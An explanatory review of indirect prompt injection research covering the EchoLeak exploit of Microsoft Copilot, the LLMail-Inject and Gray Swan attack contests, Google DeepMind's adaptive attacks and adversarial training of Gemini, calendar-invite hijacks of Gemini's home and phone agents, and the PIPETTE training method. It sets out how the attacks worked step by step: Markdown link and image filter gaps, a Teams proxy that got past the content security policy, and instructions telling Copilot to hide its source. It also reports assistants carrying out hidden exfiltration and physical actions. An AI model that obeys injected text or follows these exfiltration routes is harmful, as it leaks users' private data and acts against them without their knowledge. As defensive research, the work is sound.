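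A detector of the same kind as Prompt Shields first checked the email. Aim Labs had worded the email's instructions as if they were meant for its recipient and never mentioned an AI. Office mail is full of requests to people, so the detector had little to distinguish the attack from ordinary mail. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such detectors hard to train.

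Copilot then had to select the email when it searched for material. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, so that many different questions would match some part of it. Copilot did not separate outside mail from internal documents at this stage, and both went into the same input. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is the confused deputy problem that David C described, because an outsider is able to use Copilot's access.

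The injected instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could access into a web address and include that address in its answer. A filter was supposed to delete outside links from answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation with more than one way to write a link. The filter recognized the usual form but missed one in which the address is written separately from the link's text.

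The filter had the same gap for images. Unlike a link, an image needs no click, because the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. The attack still had to get past the browser's content security policy, a list of the sites from which Copilot's page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's own sites were, and a Microsoft Teams service on one of them would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker. An earlier route through SharePoint had required the victim to accept an invitation.

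Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, which might have pointed the victim to the strange email. But the attacker had written in the email that its reader should not mention the message, and Copilot followed this instruction.

Two of Microsoft's layers of defense worked as intended but did not stop the attack. Copilot opened only what its user could open, but the attacker wanted the user's own documents. The rule that a person must approve outgoing mail did not apply, because Copilot only displayed an answer and sent no mail. Willison recognized the case as an example of his "lethal trifecta", which combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

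EchoLeak is therefore evidence against Microsoft's claim that a successful injection would do no harm, at least as Copilot stood in early 2025. The link filter and the browser's list were both deterministic and worked as written, but their rules were incomplete. Microsoft says it looks for variants whenever someone reports a flaw, and it had already blocked data theft through Markdown images after a report from the researcher Johann Rehberger, yet this variant remained. Deterministic rules still have an advantage over a detector, because an engineer who finds a gap in them can close it completely, while an attacker can always reword an email to get past a detector.

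The case provides little evidence about spotlighting because Ravia does not say whether Copilot marked the email as untrusted. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), lists such marking among the measures that could have stopped the attack. Although the study refers to "our tests" in one place, Reddy and Gujral used only public information and ran no experiments, so their table of which mitigations would block which steps contains predictions.

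The predictions also conflict on whether excluding outside sources would stop the attack. In the table, a rule that Copilot should use only internal sources by default fails to stop the automatic leak. In the text, Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The text seems right, since the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives. But Copilot could then no longer combine a customer's email with the company's own files, which employees often want it to do. Microsoft's researchers are also working on FIDES, a system that tracks where data came from and restricts its use accordingly.

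### The repair, and whether anyone exploited the flaw

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and Aim Labs waited for Microsoft to deal with them before publishing on June 11. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

Microsoft has not explained the repair in detail. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says only that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now removes embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. They also mention, secondhand, new options for limiting Copilot's use of outside messages.

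The public catalog of security flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Both judged it easy to exploit remotely, without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one protected system into another.

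Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation three days after the disclosure. Microsoft is in the best position to know, since requests to the attacker's server would have passed through its service. But the advisory does not describe how Microsoft checked, and victims would have noticed at most a broken image. The evidence supports "no known exploitation" and comes mostly from Microsoft, whose product had the flaw.

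Copilot had at least one later flaw with a similar description. In October 2025, GCVE listed an information leak through command injection in Copilot for Word, again with no recorded exploitation. It is unclear from the short description whether the attack resembled EchoLeak.

Companies have also tried to manipulate AI assistants in ordinary use. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that aimed to plant favorable statements in assistants' memory, for example through a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The companies wanted assistants to recommend their products more favorably, which is much less serious than stealing documents, but they needed no security expertise.

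### LLMail-Inject: a contest against an email assistant

While Aim Labs was investigating Copilot, Microsoft was running a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. The main phase ran from December 9, 2024 to February 3, 2025, and a second phase with stronger mitigations followed in March and April.

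Each participant wrote an email to a fictional employee whose assistant could read and send email. The participant's email had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address when the employee had asked only for a summary or a piece of information. The assistant always read this email on two of the four levels, but on the other two it did so only if its search selected the email. On the fourth level, the participant also had to extract a profit forecast from another message.

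The organizers tested spotlighting, Prompt Shields and two other detectors, and then all of them together. One of the other detectors is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to look for injections. The other, TaskTracker, checks a model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text for signs that its task has changed. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o mini or Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft.

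Participants knew which mitigation they faced and how it worked. They could not see the assistant's answers, but after every attempt they learned whether the detector had flagged the email and whether the assistant had tried to send anything. Someone attacking a real company would rarely get such precise feedback.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase succeeded. About 21,400 emails produced exactly the message the attacker wanted but were flagged, and about 3,000 succeeded, so detectors stopped roughly 88% of the emails that would otherwise have worked. Evading detection also made attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send mail in response to 19% of flagged emails but only 4% of unflagged ones.

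The results look very different when counted by team. The next table shows the share of teams attempting the fourth level with GPT-4o mini that eventually succeeded. The last column averages over all levels and includes only teams that succeeded.

| Mitigation | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
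| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All together | 16.6% | not reported |

Results varied enormously between teams around these averages, but the order is consistent. Combining the mitigations helped a great deal. In the second phase, nobody succeeded against GPT-4o mini with all mitigations enabled. The organizers had changed the detectors, the system prompt and the filtering of special tokens at the same time, and had blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so they cannot tell which change was responsible. The second phase also lasted only five weeks and attracted fewer teams.

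When spotlighting was used with more than two emails in the input, almost no attack worked against Phi-3. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that this was because the model could not process the marked-up text at all, and they consider the GPT-4o mini results more realistic.

They later replayed the contest's attacks against models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Meta SecAlign had scored below 5% on earlier benchmarks, which rely on a few attack templates. A static test can therefore be much harder if people wrote its attacks against live mitigations. Newer models did better against fresh attacks. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 from a list of the contest's techniques, without revising any that failed, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

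### Choosing a detector's threshold

A detector usually gives each document a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a document counts as an injection. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless documents. The right setting depends on how rare attacks are and what happens to a flagged document.

The following numbers are assumptions for illustration. A service processes 10 million documents a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. In general, if m of n documents are malicious, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

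rm / (rm + f(n − m)).

With so few attacks, f matters far more than r. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 1,000 false alarms, and if the detector still caught 95 attacks, about one alarm in twelve would be real. But raising the threshold also lets more attacks through. If the stricter setting caught only 60 of the 100, the operator would have 49,000 fewer false alarms a day but miss 35 more attacks.

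Whether that trade is good depends on what happens to flagged documents. If a person spent one minute reviewing each alarm, 50,000 alarms a day would take more than 800 hours, while 1,000 would take about 17. If the assistant silently leaves flagged documents out of its answers, nobody has to review them, but one harmless document in 200 is left out and the user may never learn why an answer was incomplete.

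In July 2026, Microsoft began checking email for prompt injections before it reaches the mailbox. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), its Defender filter quarantines messages that it identifies as injections with high confidence. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Defender treats these messages like phishing mail, and describes a new rule that can keep Copilot from using outside email. A false alarm hides a genuine message from the user as well as from Copilot, which is a good reason to quarantine only when confidence is high.

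Few vendors publish false positive rates. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured them on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. The table shows those rates and the share of contest attacks each detector caught, counting only attacks that had made the assistant try to send mail. The last column applies the false positive rates to the assumed 10 million documents.

| Detector | Caught, main phase | Caught, second phase | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
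|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, two versions | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 0.0% | see below |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% | 400,000 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% | 570,000 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% | 500,000 |
| Any of them | 99.8% | not reported | 10.0% | 1,000,000 |

The researchers may have used different thresholds for the two measurements, so the rows are only approximate. But the detectors that caught nearly everything would be unusable at this volume without stricter settings, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say the same of the combination. They call Microsoft's production detector the weakest of those tested. It was also the only one with a false positive rate that a large email service could plausibly accept, and the two facts are probably connected.

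A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 emails could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, since a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At 10 million documents a day, that rate would produce 30,000 false alarms daily. To support a claim of 0.01% with 95% confidence, a vendor would need to test about 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. Those documents should also resemble the customer's own, because a detector can do badly on unfamiliar text, as Jia and colleagues' test of an early PromptGuard shows.

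Speed also limits the choice of detector, but neither Microsoft's posts nor the contest paper gives latencies. Abdelnabi and colleagues say only that LLM judges cost much more than text classifiers. Ten million documents a day is about 116 a second, so a judge that took half a second per document, also an assumed figure, would need about 58 copies running at once to keep up with average traffic.

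## Google Gemini: training a model against injection attacks

Unlike Microsoft with Copilot, Google DeepMind published attack success rates for Gemini, the model behind Google's assistants, in May 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how its researchers ran automated attacks on the model, trained the next version on the attacks that worked, and then attacked that version too. Static and adaptive tests gave very different results for the trained model.

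### A secret in the conversation

In each test, the conversation already contains a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The user then asks Gemini to summarize an email or meeting invitation that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working tool call that emails this private data to the attacker or copies it into a calendar event the attacker can see. Printing the command as text does not count.

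The attacker knows what kind of data to look for but has not seen the conversation, so one injection has to work on many users. For each scenario, the researchers generated 2,000 conversations. They used some to develop the injections over many attempts, then tested the finished injections on 500 others. They report rates for the best injection found, with one attempt per conversation.

The researchers built four automated attacks. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a black-box attack in which a model writes variations on an injection and continues only with the promising ones. To find promising injections among those that failed, TAP ranks them by how many edits would turn Gemini's response into the tool call the attacker wants. The next two attacks also use the probabilities of Gemini's outputs. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam Search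 adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make the wanted tool call more likely. In the last attack, Linear Generation, a model rewrites some successful injections in thousands of styles and settings. The researchers used it mainly to produce training data.

Google first attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash without any mitigations in place, using all 12 combinations of data type, tool and text format. In each, at least one of three attack methods (TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search) succeeded in more than 70% of conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to find.

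### Eight mitigations around Gemini 2.0

The researchers then tested eight mitigations in one scenario, in which the attacker uses the calendar to try to get a passport number. For the static test, they reused injections developed against the unprotected model. For the adaptive test, they developed new ones with each mitigation switched on. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks.

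| Mitigation | How it works | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | shows the model sample injections in its prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | marks the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
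| Self-reflection | asks Gemini whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Data detector | compares the untrusted text with Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Request detector | compares the user's request with Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Against the perplexity filter and the data detector, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the static ones. The researchers suspect that a mitigation can give an adaptive attack's search a poor signal without making the model safer. A real attacker would then use the static injections, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of the attack success rate.

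The request detector did best, probably because it never reads the attacker's text. But the researchers caution that the detectors and the warning likely work better in this simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than they would against longer attacks. The warning could also hinder a user who wants to send their passport number to a travel agent.

### Turning successful attacks into training data

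Google DeepMind also wanted Gemini itself to recognize injections. It first generated conversations with many different tools, topics and kinds of private data. It ran TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search on these conversations, then used Linear Generation to expand the successful injections into many thousands more.

For each successful injection, the researchers needed a correct response to train the model on. They gave Gemini the same conversation with the warning added and kept the response if the attack failed. The request detector then removed any response that still followed the attacker. In the remaining responses, Gemini did what the user had asked in its own usual style, which reduces the risk that training makes the model worse at other things. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which does not need prepared responses. They included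 the email tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool to test whether the resistance would carry over to it.

The next table compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with the trained Gemini 2.5 Flash when the attacker wants a passport number. Neither model had any other mitigation, and the researchers developed the attacks separately for each one.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
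| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Google DeepMind reports an average reduction of about 47%, but this is in percentage points. The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a relative reduction of slightly more than half. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search, whose random tokens almost stopped working. The average for the two attacks that use ordinary language fell only from about 91% to 62%. An attacker can choose the method, and the most effective one still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. TAP found its best calendar injection against the trained model after 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 it needed against Gemini 2.0.

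Gemini 2.5 did much better on the static test, in which the researchers replayed injections developed against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is. The 18% covers many injections and the 94.6% only the best one, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Unfamiliar tools don't explain the difference, though, because the static test also used only tools missing from the training data.

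Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 can't isolate the effect of the training, because the models differ in many other ways. The evidence that the training didn't make the model less capable is also fairly coarse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers, which put it level with other leading models. The training therefore probably didn't do serious damage, but detecting a small loss would require comparing the model with the same model trained without the attacks.

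Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had limited the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case one instruction in the prompt accounted for most of the reduction. Google DeepMind presents training as one necessary layer among several and does not expect it to make a model immune.

### Are more capable models safer?

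Google DeepMind had been running these attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became much more capable over that time, but the researchers saw no similar improvement in their resistance to injections. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A weak model can look safe only because it fails to carry out the attack. In one case, Gemini copied a placeholder into the email instead of the private data the attacker wanted.

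This finding is only about capability, and newer models may still be safer because vendors now train them specifically against injections. AutoDojo's very low rates on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are consistent with this, but they don't show whether training or general ability was responsible.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Google DeepMind tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in Google's products. In February 2025, three outside researchers reported to Google that they had attacked those products. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), describes how they put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and, in some cases, the subject lines of emails. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The attack took effect only when the victim asked Gemini about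 upcoming meetings or new mail.

Google had tried to contain such attacks. In its assistants, a central model plans the work and assigns tasks to separate agents, such as those for the calendar and the home. The agents cannot start one another, but the calendar agent passes event titles to the central model, which can start any agent. The researchers instructed the central model to wait for an ordinary reply from the user, such as thanks, and then act. By then the model was answering a new message, and it used tools unrelated to the calendar.

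In this way, Nassi and colleagues made Gemini open the windows in one of their own homes, switch on a boiler and delete a meeting. On Android phones, Gemini joined a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and opened web addresses that revealed the phone's approximate location or carried the titles of meetings and emails to an outside server. The paper lists 14 scenarios but describes no new demonstration for three of them (phishing, disinformation and a worm that spreads by email), relying instead on earlier work or on arguments from the other attacks.

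The researchers rated the risks with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored each threat for the harm it could do and for its likelihood, which depends on the equipment, skill, knowledge and time an attacker needs and on what the victim has to do. They reported that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but their own list shows ten of 14, or 71%. They rated almost all the attacks "very likely", which means easy to attempt. The paper gives no success rates, so an attack that worked one time in twenty could receive the same rating as one that always worked.

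Google DeepMind's test did not cover these attacks. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which predate the training described above. The attacks also took several turns, while Google DeepMind had measured whether an injection could immediately cause one extra tool call.

In its reply, reproduced in the paper, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although its own products carried out the attacks. It still brought planned work forward and made several changes before publication. Gemini now has to ask the user before potentially risky operations, such as controlling devices or acting across applications. Google also improved its filter for suspicious links and deployed a detector for malicious instructions. It then reran the researchers' attacks and many variations on them, and reports that the mitigations held, but gives no rates. This was close to a static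 test, so it is weak evidence about adaptive attackers.

Nassi and colleagues also estimate that the mitigations they propose could reduce the remaining risk to between very low and medium. They did not test Google's mitigations.

### Safeguards for the agent in Chrome

A browser agent encounters untrusted text on almost every page, often while the user is logged in to other sites. In December 2025, Google announced how it would protect the Gemini agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes new layers of defense on top of spotlighting and Gemini's training.

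The first is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks every action before the browser carries it out. It sees the user's goal and a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't pass instructions to it directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the agent must plan again. The request detector that did so well on Gemini 2.0 used the same principle. The critic is likely to be weak against attacks that stay within the task, such as AutoDojo's altered bill.

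The second layer limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a component that never sees untrusted content chooses which sites the agent may only read and which it may also click and type on. The browser can hide everything else from the model, including ads that a page loads from other sites. This limits the damage from a successful injection, because the hijacked agent cannot take data from an unrelated site. To guard against leaks like EchoLeak, Chrome also stops the agent from opening web addresses it composed itself unless they are known to be public. Google began with a simpler version that had only the list of sites where the agent may click and type, and planned to adjust it after seeing how often it interrupted real tasks.

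The third layer is user approval. Chrome asks the user for permission before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. The agent will also "try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. That wording suggests this check depends partly on a model's judgment and could fail. A detector also scans each page for injections while the agent works, and Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

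Parker gives no attack success rate for any of these layers. Google measures one internally, using automated attacks on test websites, and uses it to judge changes to the system. On a page for its cloud customers, Google writes that the critic vetoes a hijacking attempt "instantly", which is a much stronger claim and also needs a rate to support it. The benchmark in the next section allows a comparison with other vendors, but only for Gemini models, not for the protected browser.

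### Why thousands of training attacks may add little

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of attacks in a model's training data can be a poor guide to its robustness, though a vendor may cite that number as evidence. The researchers used two published methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They ran each method against a small open model on 560 training tasks, then trained the open model to resist the injections that had worked.

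They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks, chosen because simple static attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B on them. Each model faced one static attack and two adaptive ones, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column covers PIPETTE, the researchers' own method.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
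|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Trained on example answers | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Trained on example answers | 6 | 8 | 2 |

With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B did worse after training on 7,132 injections than on 4,282. This is the only large gap between the RL-Hammer and PISmith sets. The other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks, and the larger set did better in one of them. Even that large gap, 19 to 11, could arise by chance about one time in ten with samples this small. The results therefore show only that the 2,850 additional attacks brought no consistent benefit, not that the smaller set was better.

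He and colleagues think the reason is repetition. An attacking model is rewarded for success, so once it finds a strategy that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so the attacking model can increase it by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the attack strategies were, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They then reduced these descriptions to a "dictionary" of up to 32 basic strategies. Another model scored how fully the dictionary explained attacks from a separate source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score soon leveled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's also stopped improving early, so neither set of attacks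 became much more varied as it grew.

PIPETTE builds this measure into the attacker's reward. Besides the usual reward for success, each injection earns a bonus of

s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is how fully the current dictionary explains it. A reworded version of a known strategy earns almost nothing, and neither does a novel attack that fails. The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon loses its bonus. The score on outside attacks eventually reached about 0.6.

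Training on PIPETTE's injections produced the most resistant model in all four comparisons. But there were also more of these injections, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that lack of variety is the only cause, and they haven't checked their scoring model against human judgments.

The same concern applies to Gemini's training data. Linear Generation turned a limited number of seed injections into thousands of new ones in different styles. Google DeepMind used the same attack methods for training and testing. It is unknown whether the new injections contained many strategies or only a few.

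In the full PIPETTE method, the agent also reasons before each action about whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether its next tool call serves the user's request. During training, the researchers score each token by how much more likely it is when they tell the model to ignore the injection than when they tell it to obey. These scores identify which part of a response went wrong, whereas a single pass or fail for the whole task can teach the model to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

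The next table gives results for the full method on the same 40 tasks. The rates are the share of tasks that the stronger of the two adaptive attacks hijacked within about 250 attempts. Utility is the share of 97 ordinary tasks completed.

| Model | Hijacked before | Hijacked after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
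| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

These are large improvements with almost no loss of utility. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, already had instruction hierarchy training, but the attack still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE. Afterward the attack succeeded on four, though with so few tasks the true rate could still be above 20%. The attacker was also much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used. It was a four-billion-parameter model that revised its injections after each failure but received no information about how PIPETTE works. The largest model that He and colleagues trained has 27 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would help a frontier model as much.

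## A public attack competition and the benchmark built from it

Google DeepMind attacked only its own models, with methods it chose. A buyer comparing vendors needs results for many models tested under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for 13 models from nine developers, gathered in a public competition. Gray Swan ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

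A later round of the competition supplied attacks for a benchmark that Anthropic uses to compare its models with its rivals' models. Claude models perform far better than the others, but the way Gray Swan and Anthropic built and ran the benchmark affects how meaningful that lead is.

### Hijacking an agent without telling the user

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as a shop's booking or ordering software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

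Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. They could read the agent's response to each attempt and revise the injection before asking for a verdict, so the test was adaptive, with human attackers. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off filters around their models, and ten of the 13 models ran without extended thinking. The results therefore apply to the models rather than to the products built on them.

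In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program tested whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's visible reply, mainly on whether it hid the injection and the action from the user.

Because of the second check, the published success rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the second check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed, so its published rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The 2% is more relevant for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because telling the user afterward doesn't undo them.

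The program can also make mistakes. *CT0* (2026), which tests a model for cybersecurity work, reused attacks from the competition. In one scenario the program reported the harmful action even when neutral text replaced the injection. Such errors hardly matter among thousands of successes, but they could distort the score of a model that attackers hijack only a few times.

### Which models held up

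Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate per attempt, even though Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also had much lower rates than most of the other models.

The results look worse when counted by scenario. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%). These counts exclude four scenarios from a pilot. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario.

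Tool use was the easiest surface to attack. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded there, compared with 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding attacks succeeded less often because the scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data. Rates varied widely between models, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in computer use, and Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable there (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%).

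The competition's results support Google DeepMind's finding that capability alone does not make a model safe. Across the 13 models, scores on a difficult science test had a correlation of only −0.31 with attack success rates, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. A model's developer was a better predictor of its resistance than its science score.

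Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the user's conversation and real attackers seldom can. The rates are an upper bound in that respect, but they don't limit what more skilled attackers could achieve, because they average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners and early drafts that nobody submitted for judging. Only about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts went to the judges, and 13% of those succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts. An expert with the same access would probably do better than the published averages.

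### Attacks on strong models work almost everywhere

After the competition, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them against every model that could process them. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

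How well an attack transferred to other models depended mostly on which model it had originally beaten. The set contained only 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness.

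For companies that use several models, switching to another vendor's model is a poor backup, because the same text that beats the strongest model is likely to work on many others.

Some attacks needed almost no changes between targets. The most widely used template presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, and near-copies of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But the researchers found no single trick that explained most successes. They sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as inserting false reasoning or imitating the output of a tool, and 24 of these had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. If a detector were trained to recognize only the most successful strategy, attackers could still use many others that work nearly as well.

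### From the competition to a benchmark

Gray Swan has continued to run the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. For the early 2026 round, the organizers wrote 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to cause irreversible harm such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. The organizers then removed duplicates from the successful attacks and kept 1,130 that worked well across several models, which form the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark.

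Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives benchmark results for Anthropic's and other developers' models. The main measure is the attack success rate per scenario within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results from an enlarged version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. All the models used extended thinking.

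| Model | Within 15 attempts, July | Within 15 attempts, September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not reported | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | not reported |
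| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | not reported |

In July, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. In September, attacks on most of the other developers' models succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time. Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its successor's system card in November.

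Success rates again differed between surfaces. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall, but in 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. For a company that wants an agent to operate a desktop, the computer-use rate is the better planning figure.

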